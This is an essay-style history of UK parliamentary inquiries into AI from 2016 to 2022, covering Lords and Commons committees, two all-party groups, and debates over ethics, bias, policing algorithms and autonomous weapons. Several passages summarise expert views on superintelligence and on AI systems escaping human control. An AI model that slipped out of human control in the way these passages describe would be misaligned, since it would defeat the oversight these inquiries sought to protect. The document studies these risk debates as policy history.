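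In the hearing, though, Wooldridge had been talking about conscious machines. The committee's definition does not require consciousness, only that a machine "simulate convincingly" what people can do. Bostrom's concerns do not depend on consciousness either. A system could be capable enough to cause great harm without being aware of anything, so even if conscious machines are a long way off, that is weak evidence that dangerous ones are too.

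The chapter on public engagement returns to superintelligence. Many AI researchers had told the committee that Hollywood and sensational journalism gave the public an unduly negative view of the technology and drew attention away from immediate threats to remote ones, such as superintelligent machines. Some feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops. Sarah O'Connor of the *Financial Times* told members that putting robots or AI in a headline doubled the number of readers who clicked on it.

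Other witnesses blamed researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič wrote that scientists exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants, and the statistician David Spiegelhalter asked why AI specialists did not work with the media to get better stories published. The committee sensibly concluded that the government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI. But it treated superintelligence as a problem of public perception, while its chapter on mitigating risks covers legal liability, criminal misuse and autonomous weapons.

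The committee wrote in its summary that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality", and that the real risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". History seems to have encouraged this view. The committee commissioned research on past British policy, and the report's introduction describes two "AI winters", periods when funding and interest fell after researchers had promised too much. The committee expected investment to last longer this time, but doubted that the excitement would continue indefinitely.

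The committee had received a more worried account from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (Beard, 2017) first argued that the committee should care about how AI's benefits were distributed as well as how large they were. It then discussed the potential for future advances to pose catastrophic risk, and finally how governments might reduce such risks and how their intervention could make matters worse. Beard, who wrote it with colleagues from several institutes, placed catastrophic risk mainly under the committee's question on ethical implications.

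The committee discussed inequality and regulation at length, but its passages on general AI and superintelligence cite neither the Cambridge centre nor Bostrom's institute. Beard notes in *Lords AI Committee written evidence* that the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a sister body at Cambridge, sent its own submission. The committee quoted this submission on the technical difficulty of correcting bias. It also cited a February 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which the Oxford and Cambridge institutes had published with OpenAI and others, when discussing personalised email fraud. As in 2016, specialists in long-term risk had more influence when they wrote about near-term problems.

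The Entrepreneurs Network objected to the summary mainly by citing forecasts. In the survey it cited, AI researchers on average expected AI to write school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027 and perform surgery by 2053, and gave it an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years. These forecasts do not contradict Wooldridge, who was describing progress so far. Someone could accept that general AI had barely advanced and still think it likely within the lifetimes of people then at school. The committee considered only progress so far. It also produced no evidence that concern about distant threats was crowding out work on immediate ones, and relied on two submissions for that claim.

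### The case for ethics as a national advantage

The committee's most distinctive argument begins with investment figures. Goldman Sachs estimated that between early 2012 and mid-2016 the United States invested about $18.2 billion in AI, China $2.6 billion and the UK $850 million. The UK came third, but the committee considered it unrealistic and unhelpful to talk vaguely of "leading" the field. Jérôme Pesenti, Hall's co-chair on the government review, told members that a country of Britain's size would not be the best at everything. Canada had chosen to compete for research talent and Germany to concentrate on manufacturing, and the committee thought Britain needed a speciality too.

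The peers proposed that Britain lead on the ethics of AI. They argued that countries were asking for shared principles and that neither the United States nor China, the two leading powers, was likely to supply them. The Trump administration seemed uninterested, and a few companies dominated American AI. China showed little sign of wanting to limit the state's use of the technology. Britain, they argued, had strong computer science and humanities departments, respected law firms, the BBC and a long diplomatic tradition, and its financial technology companies could test ethical AI in practice.

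The strategy was also defensive. Researchers at the Leverhulme Centre had warned the committee about an "AI arms race" in which countries might disregard safety and ethics. The committee wanted Britain to steer other countries towards cooperation, because its own decisions would have little effect if they moved in a different direction. It asked the government to convene a global summit in London by the end of 2019 to agree a common framework for ethical AI.

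Whether ethics would bring an economic advantage was less certain. Eileen Burbidge, a technology investor, argued that companies with ethics boards and clear principles would attract more customers, and Bostrom had made a similar point about researchers. Ocado told the committee that China's lighter rules were speeding up experimentation there, which suggests that a country might also gain by being less careful. Nobody gave the committee figures for either effect. The committee was supporting a policy that ministers had already chosen. The government's Industrial Strategy of November 2017 promised to lead the world in the "safe and ethical use of data and artificial intelligence", and Theresa May repeated the ambition at Davos in January 2018.

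### Five principles and a voluntary code

Companies including IBM and Sage, a maker of accounting software, had already published their own ethical principles. The committee thought that these efforts needed coordination, and was not sure that they changed much. When members asked Timothy Lanfear of the chipmaker Nvidia how his company made sure that staff followed its principles, he struggled to answer because "as a technologist it is not my core thinking". The committee's remedy was a single code for all sectors, and it suggested five principles as a starting point:

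1. Developers should create AI for the common good and the benefit of humanity.
2. AI should be intelligible and fair.
3. Nobody should use AI to weaken people's privacy or their rights over their data, whether as individuals, families or communities.
4. Every citizen has a right to an education that prepares them to thrive alongside AI, in their mental and emotional lives as well as economically.
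5. AI should never have autonomous power "to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings".

The first resembles Bostrom's remarks in October about "the common good" and benefiting "all of humanity". The committee gave no source for it, so the connection is only plausible. If it did come from him, its meaning had changed, because he had been describing a commitment for a future in which AI succeeded on a far larger scale.

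The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation would draw up the code with advice from the Alan Turing Institute and the AI Council, a planned industry-led body. An outside organisation, perhaps the Centre itself, could check whether companies followed the code and, in extreme cases, withdraw its seal of approval. The code would have no legal force at first, but might later become the basis for legislation.

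The committee concluded that general AI legislation would be inappropriate "at this stage". The Commons committee had likewise judged it "too soon" in 2016, but the peers had collected better arguments for waiting. Chris Reed, a law professor, said that no single regime could suit every kind of AI. Jerry Fishenden of the University of Surrey warned that companies would stop calling their products AI. However, Mike Lynch, a technology entrepreneur, said that voluntary measures could not work, because people did not agree on what was acceptable. Some witnesses wanted immediate rules, but few could say which rules they wanted. The committee preferred to leave AI to existing regulators, with more resources where they needed them.

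### Explanations, bias, data and skills

The peers were stricter about explainability than their general position suggests. They considered it unacceptable to deploy any system that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Deep neural networks could not yet do this, and the peers accepted that the rule might delay some uses of them. This is the closest the report comes to recommending that developers hold back a technology until they understand it. The peers were responding to unfair or unaccountable decisions about individuals, but they faced the same problem Michael Osborne had described in 2016, when MPs asked how to verify systems that learn. Developers could not inspect the reasoning of the systems they had built.

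Bias was the main example of such harm. The committee explained that a program trained on past hiring decisions may copy the interviewers' prejudices, even if its data are accurate. Witnesses pointed to COMPAS, software that courts in several US states used to estimate defendants' risk of reoffending. Investigations had found that it commonly overestimated the risk for black defendants and underestimated it for white ones. The committee recommended more diverse teams of developers and public funding for tools to audit training data, with applications for the funding opening by spring 2019.

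The committee was concerned about large companies because of network effects. A service with more users collects more data, which improves its AI and attracts still more users. Smaller rivals and universities then struggle to catch up. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected that data differ from other assets because customers can give the same information to more than one company. The committee was not persuaded and urged the government and the Competition and Markets Authority to review how the big technology companies might be monopolising data. It did not propose breaking up the companies or making them share data.

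The Lords committee treated jobs, which had come first for the Commons committee, as one subject among many. The peers expected AI to improve many jobs, eliminate many and create others that nobody could yet name. They called for substantial public investment in lifelong retraining. To increase the supply of specialists, they recommended more doctoral places, with industry paying half the cost, conversion courses of three to six months for graduates in other subjects, and more visas.

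They also wanted schools to teach the ethical design and use of technology. Miles Berry, who had helped to draft the computing curriculum, told them that his group had included the social and ethical effects of technology for children from the age of seven. Ministers had asked for much of that material to be removed to make room for subjects such as binary arithmetic.

### Autonomous weapons

The committee disagreed with the government most sharply over the definition of an autonomous weapon. In guidance of September 2017, the Ministry of Defence said that the UK did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons. It defined an autonomous system as one "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and classed machines that followed preset rules as automated. Most other countries used a simpler test. Norway, for example, counted as autonomous any weapon that would search for,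 identify and attack targets without a human operator.

The difference matters because a drone could find and kill people unaided and still fall short of the British definition. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield, told the committee that the bar was so high that it was effectively meaningless, which would also weaken the government's promise. Kitty McKendrick, an army major and visiting fellow at Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, defended a similar distinction. She argued that if people tell a system which features to look for, it acts predictably and is not genuinely autonomous.

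Wooldridge had raised the same danger in the first session, using an example that required no advanced AI. He described a £20 drone with explosives, a camera and a cheap computer, which would fly around London until it recognised a human being and then explode. He said a good master's student could build the software. He compared the threat to landmines, against which countries had already acted together to some extent.

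The committee asked the government to bring its definition of autonomous weapons into line with other countries' within eight months. It took no position on an international ban, which 22 countries supported and Britain opposed. This is hard to reconcile with the committee's own fifth principle, that AI must never have autonomous power to hurt people. Taken literally, that principle would forbid autonomous weapons.

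### The government's reply, the Lords debate and the 2020 follow-up

The government replied in June 2018. It had little reason to dispute most of the report, which built on policies that ministers had announced only months earlier. However, it rejected the recommendation on weapons, and the Ministry of Defence said it had no plans to change its definition of an autonomous system.

Peers debated the report on 19 November 2018. The speakers included Lord Rees, the astrophysicist who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The Entrepreneurs Network had suggested in April that the committee talk to him. According to the House of Lords' *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate* (2018), Rees began by praising a "timely and balanced report", and he also described AI as still "at the baby stage". He had chaired the panel on AI safety in July 2017 at which Bostrom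 spoke, so his praise is some evidence that people worried about the long term did not regard the report as hostile, although peers customarily begin such speeches with a compliment.

The select committee ceased to exist when it reported, so the Lords Liaison Committee returned to its recommendations two years later in *AI in the UK: No Room for Complacency*, published in December 2020. The Liaison Committee thought the country had discussed principles for long enough and the government now needed to work out how to build them into real systems. It wanted the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation to publish national standards for this and the Information Commissioner's Office to train other regulators, which suggests that regulators lacked some of the knowledge that the sector-by-sector approach of 2018 required.

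The Liaison Committee also found that nobody was clearly in charge of AI across Whitehall, so it called for a Cabinet committee on AI and for ministers to fill the vacant post of Chief Data Officer. It judged that retraining plans did not match the scale of change workers faced. Britain's definition of autonomous weapons still differed from those of its partners, and the global summit on ethical AI, due in London by the end of 2019, had not taken place.

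## All-party groups and the case for long-term risk, 2017–2021

Lord Clement-Jones heard the case for taking long-term AI risk seriously a month before his select committee questioned Bostrom. On 11 September 2017 he chaired a meeting of the APPG on AI at which Miles Brundage, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that nobody could predict how fast the technology would develop, so ministers should not tie their policies to a particular time frame. Brundage also warned that countries racing to build advanced AI might neglect safety, perhaps with catastrophic consequences.

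Between 2017 and 2021, two all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) gave researchers on long-term risk a platform in Parliament. Companies paid for most of the work of the APPG on AI. The APPG for Future Generations relied on grants from charities and funds, several of them set up to reduce existential risk.

### The APPG on AI and its sponsors

The APPG on AI began work in January 2017, and its *Governance, Social and Organisational Perspective for AI* (2017) lists its first officers. Stephen Metcalfe, the Conservative MP who had taken over as chair of the Commons Science and Technology Committee, co-chaired the group with Clement-Jones. Chris Green, who had asked about value alignment in 2016, was secretary. The group's leaders included members of the Commons committee that had just reported on AI and of the Lords committee that was about to start work.

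Big Innovation Centre ran the group with money from sponsors. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, a copy of the official register entry, lists the first year's sponsors as Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, PwC, the law firm Olswang and Oxford University. There were 13 sponsors in 2020, including Microsoft and Oracle, and seven in 2021. Deloitte and PwC appear in every year for which the register lists sponsors.

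The group's evidence also included research by its sponsors. The record of the September 2017 meeting includes PwC's estimate that AI could add £232 billion to the economy by 2030, and Deloitte's finding about low-paid jobs and automation. The Commons committee, which had no sponsors, had used the Deloitte finding in 2016, so its appearance in the group's evidence does not prove favouritism.

The group spent most of its first year on ethics, law, data and the economy. In December 2017 it issued 12 pages of recommendations on data, infrastructure, skills, innovation, trade and accountability, and called for a Minister for AI in the Cabinet Office. In *The super-opportunities and super-risks of super-AI*, Wood (2017), who gave public seminars on superintelligence, welcomed the document but thought the group had failed to grasp how large the risks and opportunities might be, or how quickly AI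 might go from human-level to far greater ability.

Long-term risk did come up at the September meeting. Stephen Cave, who directed the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, sorted the issues by urgency. He listed accountability, bias, privacy and value alignment as immediate concerns, jobs and control as medium-term, and superintelligence, consciousness and personhood as long-term. Treating alignment as immediate fits the view that researchers must solve it before very capable systems arrive, although Cave simply advised Parliament to deal with the immediate issues first. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, told the same meeting that worries about a runaway "singularity" were misplaced.

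### Cambridge and the APPG for Future Generations

The other group grew out of student research. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), three members of a Cambridge student society had compared how different countries represent people not yet born. In their paper, Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan argued that such representation could help reduce existential risk, and proposed an all-party group as a first step. The APPG for Future Generations was formed in October 2017. The Labour MP Daniel Zeichner chaired it, Lord Rees was one of its officers, and its secretariat was based at CSER.

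At the group's launch in Parliament on 22 January 2018, Rees called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency" (CSER, 2018). Hanton (2018) reported in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* that he named biological, cyber and AI risks as the main technological ones.

Students and volunteers ran the APPG for Future Generations until March 2019, when Sam Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over with grant money. In its report to donors, the group named four funders: the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Running the group for the 15 months to May 2020 cost about £38,000, most of it Hilton's salary. The next 13 months cost £63,500, according to *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021). Membership rose from 23 MPs and peers in March 2019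 to 108 in June 2021. The secretariat's stated mission included helping Parliament ensure that the government was "effectively addressing existential and catastrophic risks".

Little of the group's published work was about AI. It issued papers on risk management after COVID-19 and on food shortages, and later a set of scenarios for Ukraine in 2040. Its most ambitious project was an inquiry into long-term policymaking, which took evidence from former heads of the Civil Service and the economist Angus Deaton, but the group never published the results. Hilton explains in a retrospective that the group lost its registration in March 2024, after a family emergency left it without a secretariat. It registered again and resumed its events in November 2025.

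### The joint panel on making AI safe

The two groups held a joint panel in the House of Commons on 19 July 2018, chaired by Rees, on how to make AI safe for humans. The APPG for Future Generations gives the year as 2017, but the group did not exist until October 2017. CSER gives the day as Thursday 19 July, which fits 2018 but not 2017. Bryson, who posted her remarks online, thanked another speaker for mentioning a report on malicious uses of AI that came out in February 2018. The panel took place three months after the Lords AI committee had reported, so it cannot have influenced that committee.

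Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist who had been deputy chief technology officer in Barack Obama's White House, spoke first. He expected AI to go on improving in narrow fields such as driving or chess, at a broadly steady pace. He did not expect an "intelligence explosion", in which AI that improves AI quickly leaves people behind. He thought policymakers feared the wrong things:

- Machines would not seize control, but people might lose it by building systems too complex and interconnected to understand or secure.
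- Machines would not attack people, but people would use machines to attack one another, through autonomous weapons and cyberwarfare.
- Machines would not oppress people, but people could build machines for surveillance and social control.

General-purpose language models appeared within a few years and fit Felten's forecast badly. His three warnings, about complex systems, weapons and surveillance, apply whether or not AI stays narrow.

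Bryson agreed that an intelligence explosion was unlikely, but for a different reason. She thought AI already surpassed natural intelligence "in every regard", and argued that any intelligence, natural or artificial, has to use time, energy and space to search through possible plans. An agent that chooses between 100 possible actions, twice in a row, has 10,000 plans to consider, and there are more possible 35-move games of chess than atoms in the universe. "Omniscience is not a real threat," she told the meeting, according to the text she posted.

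This argument shows that no machine can know everything, but not that the limit is near human ability. A system could be dangerous while knowing far less than everything.

Bryson wanted legislators to focus on keeping people accountable. Courts can punish or deter people and companies, but not machines, so she argued that the law should not reduce a company's liability for systems it cannot predict or maintain. In evidence to the APPG on AI the year before, she had said that auditors need not know what each weight in a neural network means, just as they can audit an accountant without examining neurons. Much of her talk was about work and inequality. She reported that chatbots at the bank RBS had increased the number of phone calls from customers but had taken over all the easy questions, so some support staff were no longer useful.

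Bostrom spoke third. He had not raised extinction before the Lords committee nine months earlier, but he did so explicitly on this panel, which was about safety. He thought there was a real chance that a general AI superior to people would emerge within a few decades. He thought recent progress supported this, because deep learning systems learn from raw data and do not need people to break each problem into parts and write the rules. He put three challenges to policymakers.

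The first was control, or how to ensure that increasingly powerful algorithms keep doing what people intend. If researchers failed, he thought it "virtually certain" that such systems would sooner or later harm humanity. The second was international coordination, because countries have always used new technologies to fight and oppress one another, and a race for advantage in AI might repeat the pattern at higher stakes. The third was the moral status of AI systems. People already accept that animals as simple as laboratory mice can suffer, but nobody had criteria for deciding when a digital mind's interests should start to count. Without such criteria, he warned, people might commit moral atrocities unknowingly.

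The last speaker, Shahar Avin of CSER, discussed what governments could regulate. He thought rules for algorithms were very unlikely to work, because ideas spread. He considered hardware much easier to govern, because countries have unequal shares of the world's computing power, but said regulators knew little about how people were using it. Data was already being debated, and he thought governments could be doing better. Influencing talent, meaning how a country educates, employs and monitors AI engineers, was in his view closest to what governments ordinarily do. In the group's account, he complained that ministers treated AI education purely as a matter of growth and paid little attention to risk.

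### Bryson's rebuttal

Bostrom spoke right after Bryson, so she answered him in her post. He had cited AlphaGo as evidence of exponential growth and proof that AI could overcome the search problem she had described. Bryson replied that Felten and Brundage had both shown graphs of linear progress in Go, and that one could have predicted to within a few months when machines would beat people. She thought people were surprised only because they ignored steady progress until it passed human level. She also doubted that AlphaGo's methods would work in spaces that nobody had designed to be fun for humans.

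Bostrom and Bryson may have been describing the same record of progress in Go. Go programs are usually rated on a scale where equal gains multiply the odds of winning by the same factor, so a straight line on that scale represents exponential growth in the odds. Steady progress is also not very reassuring, because it still passes human level and, according to Bryson, most people fail to see it coming. Her stronger objection in 2018 was her doubt about whether success at games would carry over to other tasks.

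Bryson was angrier about Bostrom's account of safety research. He had told the meeting that AI safety had been a serious subject for about five years, with a few groups working on it. She called this false because engineers had worked on safety-critical software for decades. She had completed a doctorate on engineering human-like AI in 2001 and published a paper at a symposium on safe learning agents in 2002.

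She was right about the history of the discipline, but its methods did not settle Bostrom's question. As Nick Jennings had told MPs in 2016, engineers did not in general know how to verify software that keeps learning. Bostrom was asking about systems that would both learn and exceed their makers' abilities.

### The Lords inquiry into extreme risks

In 2020 Rees and the group's secretariat also asked the Lords for a special inquiry into how the country prepares for future risks, with support from 16 other members of the group. The Lords agreed, and appointed the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning on 15 October. The secretariat considered this its greatest success so far. There is little independent evidence of the group's part in it. The philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* credits the group with supporting Rees's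 call, but Founders Pledge was recommending the group to donors. Baroness Neville-Rolfe, the minister who answered the debate in January 2023, described the committee's report as "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" by Rees, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023).

The committee's members included Rees, Clement-Jones and two vice-chairs of the APPG on AI, Lord Willetts and Baroness McGregor-Smith. Another member, Lord Browne of Ladyton, declared that he was a visiting researcher at CSER. The House had told the committee to consider risk planning for "disruptive national hazards", but the first question in its call for evidence was what respondents understood by "extreme risk", which invited answers about extinction. The inquiry received 99 written submissions and heard 85 witnesses, according to CSIC, a Cambridge infrastructure centre.

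At its hearing on technology on 13 January 2021, the committee heard from Cave, Simon Beard of CSER, John Thornhill of the *Financial Times* and Caroline Gorski of Rolls-Royce (House of Lords, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Cave criticised the national risk assessment for treating technology as a few separate dangers, such as cyberattacks and disinformation. He compared AI to steam power, saying that a committee examining the steam engine 200 years earlier might have written rules against exploding boilers but missed the industrialisation of war and the rise of communism. He proposed starting from outcomes to avoid, such as the collapse of critical infrastructure, and asking how AI might make each one more likely.

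Beard thought the assessment looked only at the immediate future and gave attacks far more attention than slow failures of whole systems, and that government secrecy made it worse. Thornhill, who had been experimenting with GPT-3, an OpenAI program that writes fluent text, feared a flood of disinformation. Gorski said a trustworthy system, which behaves as its developers expect, is not necessarily safe, because an AI could be "reliably nefarious". She also said the public debate was not yet mature enough to ask proper questions about safety.

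Nobody at this hearing discussed AI escaping human control, although one witness worked on existential risk. Rees, the member who had co-founded that witness's institute, asked whether AI would make cyberattacks worse. Only Thornhill mentioned existential risk from AI, telling members that experts disagreed widely about it and that journalists had no single answer to report.

The House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* on 3 December 2021. Its main conclusion, as summarised in UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, was that COVID-19 had shown the UK's risk management system to be deficient and too inflexible, and that the country had to prepare for dangers it had never experienced. This covers AI without singling it out. The examples in Science Media Centre's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* are pandemics, biological threats,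 climate change and space weather. The committee also called the government's approach "opaque". Beard had made much the same criticism, but other witnesses may have too. The government agreed with the spirit of the report and accepted many of its recommendations, adding that its own reviews had already identified many of the improvements.

### Whether money bought access

Critics of all-party groups say that outside money buys access to legislators, and both groups give them grounds for saying so. Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* invites industry partners to "impact" the regulatory landscape "for years to come". The group's advisory board, which helps its officers shape strategy, includes people from Meta, BT, Deloitte and Santander. Big Innovation Centre replies that it has always followed anti-lobbying and transparency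 guidelines.

The Future Generations secretariat, whose staff were paid from donors' grants, went further and drafted words for the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse to speak in the 2021 debate on the Queen's Speech. The group also sought five members willing to submit parliamentary questions for it and found seven, though it rarely used them. Brian and Hilton insist that the group and its secretariat are "not a lobby group" because their effect on the world comes through parliamentarians, but the same is true of lobbyists.

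CSER presented the group as founded by parliamentarians when it announced the group in 2017, but in its case study for the REF, the national assessment of university research, it counted the group's creation among its own researchers' effects on policy.

The joint panel is some evidence in the group's favour. Although its secretariat was at an existential-risk centre, the group gave the first two slots to speakers who thought an intelligence explosion unlikely, and published a full account of what they said. In this respect it did better than the Commons committee in 2016, where the sceptical scientists had left before Owen Cotton-Barratt gave his forecasts. But the panel took place eight months before the group had paid staff, so it is weak evidence of how the group behaved once donors were paying salaries. A balanced panel is also evidence only against the charge of one-sidedness, since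 sponsors can still influence which subjects reach Parliament.

The risk inquiry is the best test of that influence. Grants of about £38,000 paid for staff who helped to win a year-long select committee with the power to call for evidence. The committee heard 85 witnesses. Its main finding was about how government manages risk of every kind, and it left any verdict on AI to other committees.

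## Inquiries into automated decisions and policing, 2016–2022

While the all-party groups debated AI's effects over the coming decades, two select committees examined how organisations were already using data and software in ways that affected people. Their three reports, published between 2016 and 2022, all frame the issues as data ethics. The committees asked whether people had agreed to the use of their data, whether the results were fair, and how people could challenge decisions made with the help of a computer.

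### From a Council of Data Ethics to a government centre

The first of these inquiries was the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *The big data dilemma* (2016), published eight months before its report on robotics. The committee was mostly enthusiastic about big data, meaning datasets so large, fast-moving or complex that they are hard to use. It repeated an estimate that big data could add £216 billion to the economy over five years. But it also thought public distrust was often "well founded". The NHS had delayed care.data, a scheme to bring patients' records together, and the committee warned that the government must avoid a second failure.

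Consent was the hardest problem. People agree to one use of their data, but years later an analyst may combine it with other datasets for a purpose nobody foresaw. Combining datasets can also identify people in records that were supposed to be anonymous. Hetan Shah of the Royal Statistical Society told members that regulation always lags behind technology, and wondered whether Britain needed a body like the American council on big data ethics. The committee recommended a Council of Data Ethics within the Alan Turing Institute.

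In its reply, which the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee published on 26 April 2016, the government accepted the case for independent oversight and promised to "consider how" to establish a Council for Data Science Ethics. Nine days later, the Labour MP Chi Onwurah asked what the council would do. According to UKPOL's *Chi Onwurah* (2016), the minister, Matthew Hancock, began his answer by referring her to that reply.

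The council was never set up. When the committee repeated its request in the robotics report, ministers replied that the Royal Society and the British Academy were already working on the subject. The academies reported in June 2017, and the committee complained that they had covered data protection but not algorithms more generally. That November the government announced £9 million for the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

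MPs had proposed a council inside a research institute to weigh privacy and security against public benefit. The Centre instead advised ministers from inside government, and its job also included encouraging innovation. The committee welcomed it "after some false starts" and wanted the law to require it to report to Parliament every year. Ministers had promised to establish the Centre in law but never did, and in 2024 they renamed it the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

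### Bias, and a tool that predicted reoffending

Stephanie Mathisen of the charity Sense about Science suggested the second inquiry when the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the public what it should investigate. The 2017 election interrupted the work, and a new committee under the Liberal Democrat Norman Lamb finished it. Its report, *Algorithms in decision-making* (2018), draws on 78 submissions and 21 witnesses, and quotes the five ethical principles that the Lords AI committee had proposed five weeks earlier.

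Like the Lords committee, the MPs heard that recruitment software can copy past prejudice. Witnesses described other ways in which software that learns from examples can treat people unfairly. The examples may be unrepresentative. A black researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that widely used face-recognition software did not recognise her face, because developers had trained it mostly on white ones. A bank may also refuse a loan to a reliable borrower from a small minority because its software has data on too few similar customers to make a confident prediction. Software can also use correlations that a court should ignore. Courts in Broward County, Florida, used a program whose questions included whether a defendant's parent had ever been to prison.

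The committee's main British example was the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which Durham Constabulary developed with a Cambridge researcher. It predicted how likely a suspect was to offend again, to help custody officers decide whether to offer a deferred prosecution, which lets the suspect avoid court by meeting certain conditions. HART was trained on more than 100,000 custody events over five years and used 34 predictors, including age, gender, postcode and past criminal behaviour.

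The Royal United Services Institute, a security think tank, had identified the danger that HART would rate someone with a long record elsewhere as safe, because the only police records it used were Durham's own. The tool could also rate harmless people as dangerous because of where they lived. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that HART drew partly on profiles from the credit-reference company Experian, which sort people by postcode, family composition and occupation.

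Durham removed a postcode field after a review, but this may not have solved the problem. Louise Amoore, a professor at Durham University, told members that American software for predicting the outcomes of criminal trials still used substitutes for race after its developers removed race from the data.

Durham's police replied that critics should not demand "some hypothetical perfection" and should ask what would happen without HART. They said the tool made decisions more consistent and that an officer always took the final one. They were also comparing its forecasts with decisions that officers made unaided. The police inspectorate thought that wider use of such technology could free officers' time and would probably be cost-effective.

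If HART forecasts better than officers do, that is a strong argument against banning it. Better forecasts would not answer Amoore's objection that a lawyer can cross-examine an eyewitness but not a correlation. Testing HART against unaided officers also cannot show how officers behave once they have seen its score.

The officer's role also mattered legally. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect two days after the report came out, gives people the right to avoid significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". If an officer decides, the right does not apply, even if the officer always follows the software's suggestion. A working party of European data protection regulators proposed the sensible test that human involvement should count only if people regularly change the software's decisions and have the authority to do so. The committee recognised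 this grey area, but its report gives no figure for how often Durham's officers overruled HART.

The committee's main remedy was for the government to publish, by default, an explanation of how an algorithm works when it affects people's rights and liberties. The explanation should be good enough for a reasonable person to challenge the result. The committee did not call for such tools to be banned or licensed, and it left the new Centre to judge the value of audits, certificates and ethics boards.

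### The dispute over a right to an explanation

Several witnesses wanted a legal right to an explanation. The GDPR mentions one only in a recital, which is introductory text and not legally binding. The Data Protection Bill then before Parliament let people ask for the reasoning behind a decision only if the intelligence services had processed their data. University College London wanted a stronger right that also covered decisions made partly by software, including those made with HART.

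The objections were mostly practical. The Royal Statistical Society doubted that one legal standard could suit so many uses. The Turing Institute named trade secrets and copyright as two of the biggest obstacles. Openness can also help people cheat. After Google published its original search algorithm, spammers paid one another for links to push their sites up the results. Janet Bastiman, who submitted written evidence, thought most people could not challenge a machine-learning system even if they had its full structure and training data.

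All but the first of these objections are mainly about publishing an algorithm's inner workings. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute proposed explaining a decision without opening the "black box", by saying what would have changed the outcome. A bank, for example, would tell a rejected applicant that she would have got the loan if she had earned £15,000 more. This works well when the decision depends on a few things that a person can change. A suspect whom HART rated as high-risk because of his age could not change his age, but he would at least know what to contest.

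The committee endorsed the principle, calling for explanation and "as much transparency as possible", but did not ask Parliament to legislate for a right. It told the Centre and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, to consider how people might formally challenge decisions. The government's response of 10 September 2018 gave the Centre an "ongoing role" in reviewing whether existing rules were adequate, according to Civil Service World's *Government snubs call for algorithms 'right to explanation'*. Lamb then wrote to the Information Commissioner to ask what part she would play, according to the same publication's *Science committee chair seeks clarity on ICO's role in algorithms oversight*.

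The inquiry came close to discussing loss of control once, when Pavel Klimov of the Law Society warned that with software that learns, "humans may no longer be in control of what decision is taken". In 2016, after Nick Jennings told MPs that nobody really knew how to verify adaptive software, members had gone on to ask about machines escaping control. The committee still included Graham Stringer, who had asked the "Terminator" question, but in 2018 it put Klimov's remark in a section on transparency.

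The committee treated the Asilomar principles similarly. It called the principles, which came from a January 2017 conference organised by the Future of Life Institute, "industry-led". It mentioned only those on research funding, transparency, privacy and shared prosperity, and left out the one on planning for catastrophic and existential risks.

### What the committee asked of public bodies

Civil servants told members that no single department was responsible for overseeing algorithms across the public sector. HM Revenue and Customs, the tax authority, aimed to automate 10 million processes by the end of 2018. The committee asked the government to publish and maintain a list of algorithms with significant effects that central departments were using or planning to use, and to appoint a minister to oversee them. It also wanted organisations to publish at least a summary of the impact assessments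 that the GDPR requires for high-risk uses of data.

The government neither accepted nor rejected the MPs' call for a list of algorithms and pointed to its Data Ethics Framework instead, according to UKAuthority's *Government swerves MPs call for algorithm list*. More than three years later, ministers presented a standard for algorithmic transparency in the public sector (Hansard, 2021). The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had already called for more openness. Its *Review into bias in algorithmic decision-making*, published in November 2020, drew partly on research into police data analytics, according to Research Live's *CDEI calls for transparency and guidance on algorithms*.

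### Three scandals as evidence

In 2015 the Royal Free, a London NHS trust, gave DeepMind access to 1.6 million identifiable patient records. The Information Commissioner ruled in July 2017 that the trust had broken data protection law. In its 2018 report, the Commons committee discussed the deal mainly as a bad bargain, because the trust had received no money. Shah said the NHS had been "seduced by the magic of the algorithm company" and had not realised that its data was the valuable part. The committee therefore asked for a model contract that would get more value for the public, and discussed consent elsewhere.

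The Cambridge Analytica affair broke in March 2018, as the inquiry was ending. About 270,000 Facebook users had taken a personality quiz whose app also collected data on their friends, for a total of at least 87 million people. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, allegedly used the data to target campaign messages. The committee called this a "test case" for data protection law. It concluded that the friends had clearly not given consent, and asked the Centre and the Information Commissioner to review the lessons. The case also exposed a weakness in the Commissioner's powers, since she had to get a High Court warrant to see the company's data. The government amended the Data Protection Bill to address this before the committee reported, and the committee welcomed the change.

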